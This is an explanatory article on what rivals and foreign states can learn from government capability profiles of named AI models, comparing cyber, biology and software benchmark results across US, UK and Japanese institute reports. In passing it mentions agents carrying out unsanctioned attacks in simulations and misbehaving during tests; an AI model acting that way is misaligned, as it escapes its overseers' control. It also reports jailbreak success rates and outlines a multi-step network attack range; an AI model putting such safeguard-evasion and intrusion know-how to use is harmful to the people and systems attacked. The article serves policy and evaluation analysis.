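# What rivals and foreign states learn from government reports on named AI models

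## What are government capability profiles, and who can use them?

A government capability profile is a published set of test results showing what one named AI model can do. Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan write these profiles to inform officials, companies and the public about a model's capabilities and how easily people could misuse it. Anyone can read them, including the developer's competitors and the governments of rival countries.

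One result from July 2026 shows the kind of information such readers can find. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run American models on the same tests for comparison. The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the American models' scores. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite command-line software in another programming language, Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.1, GPT-5.5 78.0, Claude Opus 4.8 60.7 and GLM-5.2 41.7. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks private, so a rival could not have run it. Most rivals could not have run Mythos Preview either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company limited the model to trusted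 defenders of computer systems.

A competitor can learn from this table that Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, scored about 19 points higher than the publicly released Opus 4.8, and where Mythos Preview had little or no lead. Its margin of error on PortBench overlaps with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles. Mythos Preview's largest lead over GPT-5.5 was in writing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), where it scored 57.2 against 40.7. CAISI ran the American models with their system-level safeguards (the filters around a model that block some requests) switched off, so the figures are probably closer to the models' full ability than anything an ordinary customer could measure.

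### The institutes

The American centre has had three names in two years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

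That counterpart, UK AISI, has tested leading models since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute.

The American centre's task changed when it was first renamed. When CAISI released its first report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it explained that President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and assess the state of international AI competition. Companies use the term competitive intelligence for what they learn about a competitor by lawfully collecting and analysing open information. Part of CAISI's published work is competitive intelligence produced by a government about foreign firms.

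### How the institutes make a profile

The developers gave the institutes access to the models in the first two profiles before release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a limited period of access in which staff at both institutes ran separate but complementary tests. They used question sets, usually graded by another model with a human check, and agent tasks, in which the model works through a job step by step with software tools. Scientists also probed the model by hand, and machine-learning experts tried to break its safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the model came out and published a report afterward. They did the same with OpenAI's o1 a month later. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity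 and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security among those who helped.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, needs no such arrangement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced some of the scores that Z.ai had published. In its account, CAISI doesn't mention showing Z.ai the findings before publication.

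Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, falls somewhere in between. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out after Moonshot released the model but before its planned date for releasing the weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted.

A single report can use both routes, so a profile of a Chinese model can rest partly on private access to American ones. CAISI accessed the American models in its GLM-5.2 report through cloud services, but the versions sold to the public have system-level safeguards turned on. Anthropic and OpenAI must therefore have supplied or unlocked special versions, including at least one of a model that the public could not use at all.

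### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Some benchmarks are public, so anyone can run them on any model they can access. Others are private, which also prevents developers from training on the tasks.

To test hacking skills, the institutes rely heavily on capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, puzzles in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. CAISI's CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark draws on 285 difficult ones. Each CTF task tests a single skill, while a cyber range is a whole simulated network that the model has to work its way through. The Last Ones, a range that UK AISI uses, has about 20 machines on four subnets and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms,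 so finishing the range is easier than breaking into a well-run company.

Models are erratic, so their scores depend heavily on how many attempts they get. Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A task that a model solves one time in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of counting as solved under Pass@10. Kimi K3 finished the range The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today, and the best closed models in the Kimi K3 report finished it in 6 or 7. Under Pass@10, all of these models solved the range. Pass@10 may be the right measure for someone worried about a patient attacker, but a rival assessing a competing product's reliability needs the number of successes.

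Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests.

This effort is part of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, scaffolds and computing budget. An example came from Japan in October 2026. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute had tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, on the 41 exploit-writing tasks of the public benchmark ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 in the first run, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. According to the logs, it had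 never called the tool that grades submissions in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings that governed how the software handled the model's reasoning from one step to the next. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. Anyone who had seen only the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was worse at these tasks than its old one. The institute could not work out how much each setting had contributed.

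Computing budgets have a similar effect. UK AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes both its measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving. Scores also vary between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, published six days later, so a competitor should not rely heavily on a gap of two or three points.

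### Who reads them, and for what

A rival developer in the same country, such as OpenAI reading about Anthropic, wants to know what level of capability it has to beat and how much its competitor's customers pay for it. It can buy access to most of the competitor's models and test them itself, so a profile is probably most useful to it when the model is restricted or the test is private.

Foreign developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot can use the same figures as a target, and they also get a free outside audit of their models. Foreign governments want to know how far their own industry leads or trails, what an attacker could do with a model that anyone can download, and whether their agencies should use it.

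Some readers of these reports have cited them publicly. Fasano and colleagues quoted CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 in Anthropic's analysis of the model twelve days after the assessment was published. Japan's institute compared CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 (about 9.8) with Z.ai's figure (about 8.7) and its own, and pointed out that CAISI had taken the best of three attempts at each task, while the institute had allowed one. These are mild cases, since both readers could download GLM-5.3 and test it themselves, and both did.

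The easiest thing to learn from a profile is how capable a model is. CAISI's composite score, which summarises many tests in one number, was 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1,260 for GPT-5.5 and 749 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. On the same page, CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI looked only at cyber skills and found a smaller gap of four to seven months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. An American developer could use such figures as a rough guide to how long a lead lasts.

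Profiles also expose weaknesses. In 2025 the most secure of three DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Profiles can include data on adoption too. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its own first month.

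The direction of a competitor's work is harder to infer, because a score describes the finished model, not how the developer trained it. GLM-5.3 reached the highest grade of exploit on eight tasks, while GLM-5.2 had reached it on none of them. A reader could suspect that Z.ai had worked on exploit writing in particular, but general improvement might also explain the change. The trade press publishes such guesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's shortfall.

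All of this involves lawfully reading public documents. Espionage, such as stealing a model's weights or breaking into a developer's network, can reveal far more. So could a leak from an evaluator, because the institutes don't publish everything they find. UK AISI, for example, tested both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on biology and published neither set of findings. A government that stopped publishing profiles would cut off lawful readers without making espionage or leaks any harder.

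### The profiles so far

The table lists the main named profiles from November 2024 to December 2026. In the last column, "pooled" means the institute averaged several models into one figure without giving each model's score.

| Model and month | Publisher | Access | Domains | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Nov 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | From the developer, before release | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Per model; the summary gives only the best reference score |
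| o1 (Dec 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | From the developer, before release | Cyber, biology, software and AI development | Per model; the summary gives only the best reference score |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (Sept 2025) | CAISI | Open weights | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Per model, with some pooled US figures |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | CAISI | Open weights | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, censorship, adoption | Per model |
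| Claude Mythos Preview (Apr 2026) | UK AISI | Closed model on limited release | Cyber | Per model |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | UK AISI | Closed model | Cyber | Per model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | CAISI | Open weights, on CAISI's servers | Cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | Per model, plus composite scores |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | CAISI | Open weights, on CAISI's servers | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, agent security, safeguards | Per model, including named US models |
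| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (July 2026) | UK AISI | Open weights | Cyber | Per model for these two |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI | Hosted model, weights not yet out | Cyber | Per model for Chinese models; leading US models partly pooled |
| GLM-5.3 (Sept 2026) | CAISI | Open weights | Cyber | Per model for GLM-5.3 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 (Oct 2026) | Japan's AISI | Open-weight and closed models | Exploit writing | Per model |
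| GLM-5.3 (Oct 2026) | Japan's AISI | Open-weight model | Exploit writing, cost | Per model |

UK AISI has also written reports on named models that deal more with how a model behaves than with what it can do. It reported on whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 were misaligned, and on unsanctioned attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out in simulations. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead draws on two years of tests to describe where the technology as a whole is going.

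Every profile of a named model on NIST's list since the start of 2025 is about a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The newest covers GLM-5.3, and by November 2026 ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The only US government profiles of American models in the table are the two joint reports from the end of 2024.

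## What did the US–UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 disclose?

In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published a full technical report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to go with their short web summary. A month later, they did the same for OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Analysts at OpenAI and Anthropic could use the reports to study each other's models. The full reports contained much more than the summaries, including scores on individual tasks and notes on how the models failed.

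The scores below are too old to use for judging current models. The hardest task that any of these models solved on the public hacking benchmark had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes. By 2026, UK AISI was testing models on whole simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The scores still show how much a detailed government profile of an American model can reveal.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model in that report | o1 | Best reference model in that report |
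| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench, 40 public hacking tasks (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI hacking tasks, "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI hacking tasks, "cybersecurity apprentice" level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% (the report gives both) | 46% |
| MLAgentBench, improving machine-learning models (average score) | 57% | 48% or 46% (the report gives both) | 48% | 49% |
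| UK AISI software engineering (average success) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI general reasoning (average success) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Biology

The published biology results all come from US AISI. It used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. These contained 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on molecular cloning, 108 on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, 181 on scientific figures and 244 on tables. LAB-Bench had also collected answers from PhD-level experts, which gave US AISI a human score for comparison.

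Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet scored significantly below the experts in every category except tables. US AISI then gave it a Python interpreter with some standard bioinformatics packages for the sequence and cloning questions. Its sequence score rose to slightly above the experts', but the tools had no clear effect on its cloning score, which stayed well below theirs. The run with tools is the fairer comparison because the experts were also allowed tools for those two categories.

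With similar tools, o1 came close to matching the experts on sequences. It also fell short on cloning with one attempt per question. But US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 did about as well as the experts when US AISI ran each cloning question 20 times and took the most common answer. US AISI didn't try this on the 600 sequence questions because it would have cost too much.

US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format was helping the models. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer choices, and the scores of o1 and most other models fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. An analyst could conclude that the multiple-choice scores somewhat overstated how well o1 could do without answer choices.

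US AISI presented its biology results as bar charts, so a rival could only estimate the scores from the heights of the bars.

### Hacking

UK AISI gave both models 47 capture-the-flag tasks. Fifteen came from a public student competition, and UK AISI staff and outside experts had written the other 32 privately. Reviewers rated each task by the skill a person would need to solve it. The levels included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, and "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Only a few tasks were rated above apprentice level.

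US AISI and UK AISI reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 82% for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the 14 apprentice-level tasks, the upgraded model solved five (36%), its predecessor four (29%) and GPT-4o none.

The upgraded model improved most clearly at exploiting flaws at the non-expert level, solving 82% of 17 tasks compared with the older model's 59%. It also solved 72% of the non-expert network tasks, but none of the four harder ones. The model scored slightly lower on UK AISI's private tasks than on the public ones. This could mean it had seen some of the public tasks in training, but both sets were small and they also differed in other ways.

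On the same 47 tasks, o1 scored 79% at the non-expert level, against 90% for the upgraded Sonnet. The o1 report is inconsistent about the apprentice level. Its opening list of findings gives both models 46%, but its results section gives o1 36% and Sonnet 46%, and the web summary by US AISI and UK AISI matches the results section. The lower figure is probably right, although it doesn't fit the report's count of 13 tasks at this level, since five out of 13 would be 38%. An analyst at Anthropic who read only the opening list would have thought that OpenAI's model had matched Sonnet at the apprentice level.

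US AISI ran a separate test, Cybench, which contains 40 public tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each task and up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5% of the tasks at least once, compared with 35% for o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. US AISI said this difference was smaller than its measurement error.

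The full o1 then solved 45%, while o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet each solved 35%. The margins of error, about eight percentage points on each score, overlap here too. But US AISI and UK AISI also reported that o1 solved every task that any other model solved, plus three more. The margins mostly reflect how the scores might change with a different set of tasks, and o1 was clearly ahead on these 40.

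### Software and AI development

MLAgentBench tests how well an agent can improve a machine-learning model, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. US AISI used nine of its 13 tasks and scaled the results so that 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%. US AISI and UK AISI put the best reference model at 48% in their list of findings but 46% in their results table. US AISI didn't consider the upgraded Sonnet's lead statistically significant. The average for o1 was 48%, about the same as for o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet.

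UK AISI used its own collection of software, machine-learning and general reasoning tasks, with just over half of the task types adapted from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Some tasks were short, such as repairing a broken Linux server, while others would take an expert several hours. Upgraded Sonnet succeeded in 5% of its attempts at the longer machine-learning tasks, and o1 in 2%.

The upgraded Sonnet appears in both reports, so an analyst can check how steady the scores are. They changed a lot on MLAgentBench. The December results table lists eight of the nine November tasks. On those eight, the upgraded Sonnet's average fell from about 58% to 49%, and the older Sonnet's fell from 44% to 30%. US AISI tested the same models in December, but it raised the limit from 60 messages per attempt to 100, added a two-hour cap on tool running time, and made ten attempts at each task instead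 of five.

Scores on individual tasks changed even more. On a task where the agent has to make a language model run faster, the older Sonnet scored 47% in November and the upgraded one 10%. In December, the older model scored 3% on the same task and the upgraded one 9%. From the November scores, a competitor could have concluded that Anthropic's upgrade had damaged a commercially valuable skill. But the 47% had a margin of error of 22 percentage points, so a careful analyst would have doubted it from the start.

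### Safeguards

Only the Sonnet report covers safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI both found that known attacks could get past the safeguards in the version they tested, and that the model then answered most of the harmful requests it should have refused. UK AISI judged that these safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The institutes said their results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, so a rival would not have learned of a weakness specific to Anthropic. They also noted that a developer can use other measures against misuse, which they did not test.

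### What a rival could use

The overall scores were probably the least useful part of the reports for a competitor. Most were within a few points of the scores of models that competitors already knew, and US AISI's testers warned that smaller differences might come from how they had set up the agents. For the Sonnet report, for instance, they had tuned the agents to work particularly well with Anthropic's models.

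The Cybench tables reveal more, listing each task's category, the fastest human team's time and each model's success rate over ten attempts. No model in either report solved any of the 16 tasks that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. This showed every developer roughly the limit of what its competitors' models could do at the end of 2024, at least with this scaffold and budget.

The tables also show that o1's higher score came from three cryptography tasks that only o1 solved. US AISI and UK AISI recorded ten successes in ten attempts on one of them, three on another and one on the last, so o1 could do only the first reliably. An analyst at Anthropic might have guessed that OpenAI's training in step-by-step reasoning helped o1 with mathematical puzzles. It would only have been a guess, since three tasks are very few and the report doesn't explain the result.

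US AISI also plotted how many tasks each model had solved after a given number of messages. Cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the upgraded Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%, so raising it above 100 would probably have helped little. The curve for o1 kept rising after the other models' curves had started to flatten. This may have been the most interesting result in the o1 report for a competitor building agents, because it suggested that o1 could make better use of long runs.

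In the Sonnet report, UK AISI also looked for where the model got stuck. Its experts gave Sonnet hints or corrected it partway through tasks it had failed alone. In one task, it consistently found two of the three flaws but showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra hints. In another, it couldn't write a working exploit even after the experts gave it the strategy and part of the code. In a network task, it made a correct plan once it understood the problem but failed to carry it out. These results suggest that the model was better at diagnosing a problem than at completing the task.

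UK AISI saw something similar in a programming task that involved removing duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. The upgraded Sonnet tried a wider range of solutions than the other models, but it didn't try its programs on a small sample first or measure which parts were slow, and it often went straight for a plausible answer without experimenting. Anthropic could use such notes most directly, by training the model to work more carefully. A rival could check its own models for the same habit.

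US AISI disclosed a method from its biology tests that any developer could copy. It named the Python packages it had given the models and explained that it had improved the setup by reading the logs of trial runs and fixing the errors agents commonly made. The same tools also significantly improved o1-preview's score on sequence questions, so a competitor could see that the gain didn't depend on anything special about Claude and could try the method on its own model.

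The reports also contain a few engineering facts. The best known is that the early o1 had trouble with tool calls and output formatting, and the detailed results give some idea of how much this may have mattered. Bugged Tools is a set of tasks in which the agent has to notice when its software tools are faulty. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for the upgraded Sonnet. But on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that can involve web browsing, o1 scored higher than all the other models at each of the three difficulty levels.

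An analyst who read this as a strong model with a fixable defect would have gone a little too far. UK AISI didn't say that the tool-calling trouble caused the low Bugged Tools score, and the trouble can't explain all of o1's gap with the upgraded Sonnet. Without Bugged Tools, o1's average for software engineering would rise from 50% to about 54%, while the upgraded Sonnet's would be about 66%. The tool-calling trouble may have lowered o1's scores on other tasks too, but the report gives no way to measure that.

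An appendix to the Sonnet report also discloses that US AISI graded the answers to harmful requests with a non-public "helpful-only" version of the upgraded Sonnet, so that the grading model wouldn't refuse to read them. A competitor learned from this that Anthropic had such a version and had let a government institute use it. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published in June 2024, had already shown that the company made helpful-only models by including one in its charts.

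Neither report describes the model's architecture, its training data or the amount of computing used to train it. A company that wanted to build its own o1 would have learned what to aim for and a few weaknesses to avoid, but not how to build the model.

### What the developers had already published

The government reports appeared four weeks after the upgraded Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's, when both developers had already published their own test results. Rivals therefore gained only what the governments added to those results, which was a good deal about the upgraded Sonnet and rather less about o1.

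Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* gave detailed scores for coding, mathematics, reading charts and operating a computer through screenshots. It also gave the model's knowledge cutoff, April 2024, which is more than either institute disclosed about training. But it described the risky capabilities only in words. On hacking, for example, it said that the model had improved at "certain types of capture-the-flag challenges". The institutes' figures for hacking and biology were therefore new information about the upgraded model.

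Anthropic had also left OpenAI's o1 family out of its tables because those models compute for much longer before they answer. US AISI did compare the upgraded Sonnet with o1-preview. On Cybench, Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of all its attempts and o1-preview in 25.8%. OpenAI could see that Anthropic had matched its new reasoning model on these tasks without the longer computation.

The government tests also gave competitors a way to check Anthropic's marketing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) claimed particularly significant gains in coding, and the company's own figures supported this. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real problems in public software projects, up from 33.4% for the earlier version. In UK AISI's tests, the average software engineering score rose only from 64%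 to 66%.

That small rise combines large gains on some tasks with large drops on others. The upgraded model scored 95% at debugging small software libraries, up from 60%, but 20% on a programming task that would take an expert an hour, down from 50%. Some of these figures come from 20 attempts or fewer, so I wouldn't read much into any one of them.

 OpenAI's analysts could reasonably have suspected that Anthropic's coding gains were narrower than its own benchmarks suggested, and no more than that.

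In several areas, OpenAI had already disclosed more about o1 than the governments did. In its system card for the o1 models (a developer's own account of a model's tests and risks), OpenAI (2024) said it had trained them with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It described the training data in general terms, as a mix of public data, data from partners and datasets made in-house, and gave no figure for training compute.

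OpenAI also tested whether o1 could help with making biological weapons, while US AISI had tested only ordinary laboratory research. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and rated the risk as medium. The two sets of tests overlap on one set of 108 protocol questions. OpenAI removed the answer options from these questions and, like US AISI, found that o1 scored below human experts.

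The two documents report similar results on software and AI development. OpenAI found that o1 did about as well as o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified (40.9% against 41.3%), and US AISI found almost no difference between the two models on MLAgentBench.

Even the tool-calling trouble was partly public. OpenAI's system card includes results from METR, which had tested an earlier checkpoint (a version saved during development). METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including cases where the model didn't use its tools correctly. The checkpoint seemed to do worse than a model already on the market when it ran in a simple scaffold, but it did about as well as people given two hours per task when the scaffold was adapted to it. The institutes confirmed that a later version still had problems and added the detail about output formatting, but a competitor who had read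 the card already knew the main point.

The governments' hacking results added the most to what was publicly known about o1. OpenAI had tested it on more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and found it did no better than o1-preview and sometimes worse. o1 solved 13% of the professional-level tasks and o1-preview solved 16%. At the college level, they solved 13% and 25%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview following instructions better. US AISI found the reverse on Cybench, with o1 ten percentage points ahead.

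The tasks were different, and US AISI allowed up to 100 messages per attempt, while OpenAI allowed 60 rounds of tool use. US AISI had also adapted its scaffold to o1. A rival who compared the two documents had good reason to think that o1 was better at hacking than OpenAI's own scores implied.

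## What does a profile add to what a rival can test for itself?

If a model is on sale, a competitor can find out how good it is without a government's help. It can buy access, run public benchmarks, try the model on its own private tasks and read the developer's system card. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gives results for 15 hacking scenarios on the company's own simulated networks. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of them at least once in 16 tries, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI also reported that when GPT-5.5 searched browsers and other widely used software for flaws, it found promising leads but was poor at deciding which ones deserved more work.

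OpenAI included UK AISI's main results in its card for GPT-5.5. The card said that the model had finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI's own report on GPT-5.5 therefore contained less new information.

Rivals can often test a model themselves, which is the main reason to think that profiles leak little. That argument is strong for models anyone can buy, but weaker when government testers have something a rival lacks, such as access to a restricted model, a version without safeguards or a set of private tests. Government testers can also run several companies' models on one setup, and readers may trust them more than they trust a developer. All of this applies to UK AISI's 2026 reports on GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

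### A model that rivals could not buy

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that around 40 organisations had access.

Everyone else could read UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) within a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial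 control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so UK AISI couldn't tell how well it would attack industrial equipment.

UK AISI plotted several OpenAI models on the same chart, including GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 came second, so GPT-5.4 can't have averaged more than 16 steps. OpenAI could see in mid-April that its model was no better on this test than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was already selling, and was at least six steps behind the model Anthropic was holding back.

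Some of this would have come out anyway. Anthropic's system card ran to 244 pages and was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Some large competitors also had the model itself. Anthropic listed Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as launch partners in *Project Glasswing*, its early-access programme for defenders. They were given the model for defensive security work, and it's unclear whether they were free to benchmark it for other purposes. OpenAI wasn't on the list, so UK AISI's report was probably most useful to it and other developers without access, including those in China.

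A month later, UK AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that it had received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. UK AISI noted that its estimates can change with a later version of the same model, without any new release.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that UK AISI's first results came from an early internal checkpoint, and that Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities, which suggested that Anthropic had improved it since launch. If Epoch AI is right, the first report understated the real product from the start, and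 any competitor that relied on it underestimated Anthropic for a month.

Ten attempts are also very few. If the two checkpoints were equally good, luck alone would give the newer one a lead of three or more successes on The Last Ones about one time in eight. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the difference is real, as do the other benchmarks that Epoch AI collected.

### A version without safeguards

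A competitor could buy access to GPT-5.5, but testing its hacking skills was harder. OpenAI published examples of how different versions respond when asked for an exploit for a known flaw. The ordinary version declined and offered defensive help, such as a program to check whether a system was vulnerable. The version for vetted security professionals wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. A rival that ran a hacking benchmark on the ordinary version would have counted refusals as failures and scored the model too low.

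Government testers can avoid most of these obstacles. OpenAI gave both UK AISI and CAISI a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer hacking requests. In its *Incident Report* (2026), on agents that misbehaved during a test, UK AISI said that developers let it switch off their filters as a trusted partner. It added that the models it had tested weren't commercially available in that form. A competitor can therefore learn from UK AISI's scores about abilities it would have trouble measuring itself, even in a product it already pays for.

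A government's tests have an advantage over a rival's in only a few subjects. Safeguards block hacking and some biology, but they rarely affect ordinary programming, mathematics or office work, where a rival's own tests should be about as good as a government's. The advantage in hacking may be shrinking. In October 2026, Anthropic opened three tiers of access through which security teams can apply to use its most capable models with less blocking, though it might not accept a team from OpenAI.

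### Private tests

UK AISI doesn't publish its shorter hacking tasks, so a competitor can't run them itself. It learns little from another model's score of 73% unless it knows how its own model did on the same tasks. OpenAI knew this because UK AISI had tested its models too. GPT-5.4 had averaged 52.4% on the expert tasks, so OpenAI could roughly estimate Anthropic's lead. A company whose models UK AISI had never tested would have learned much less.

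Cost is not much of an obstacle to a rival producing its own profile. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten would cost about $850. A rough answer costs less. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 short runs were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, although it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve.

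The rival lacks the range, The Last Ones, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) outlines it. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database in 32 steps, which fall into nine groups, from scouting the network to stealing passwords and moving between machines. The agent is a standard one with common hacking tools. A large developer could build a similar range from that description, and OpenAI already has ranges of its own, but it still couldn't run Mythos Preview on them.

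A high score on private tasks is easier for a competitor to believe than one on a public benchmark, because the developer may have trained its model on the public tasks.

### Rival models on one setup

Developers' own figures are hard to compare. OpenAI counts one of its network scenarios as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. For its capture-the-flag puzzles, it runs 16 attempts and reports the chance of at least one success in 12. Another company may use a different number of attempts, different software around the model and a different budget. UK AISI tests different developers' models in much the same way, so readers could compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement.

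GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked about equal on the shorter tasks. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall, though its lead was within the margin of error. On expert tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% at least once in five attempts, the highest figure UK AISI had recorded. Its average success rate was 66.7%, the second highest. Mythos Preview's 73% was presumably the highest, but the margin of error on GPT-5.5's score was about 16 percentage points, so the gap is very weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. OpenAI's percentages are consistent with a set of only 21 expert tasks.

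The published figures for The Last Ones don't all agree:

| Model | Where the figure appeared | Attempts that finished the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | UK AISI, April | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | UK AISI, May | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's system card | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Digital Today | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI, May | 3 of 10 |

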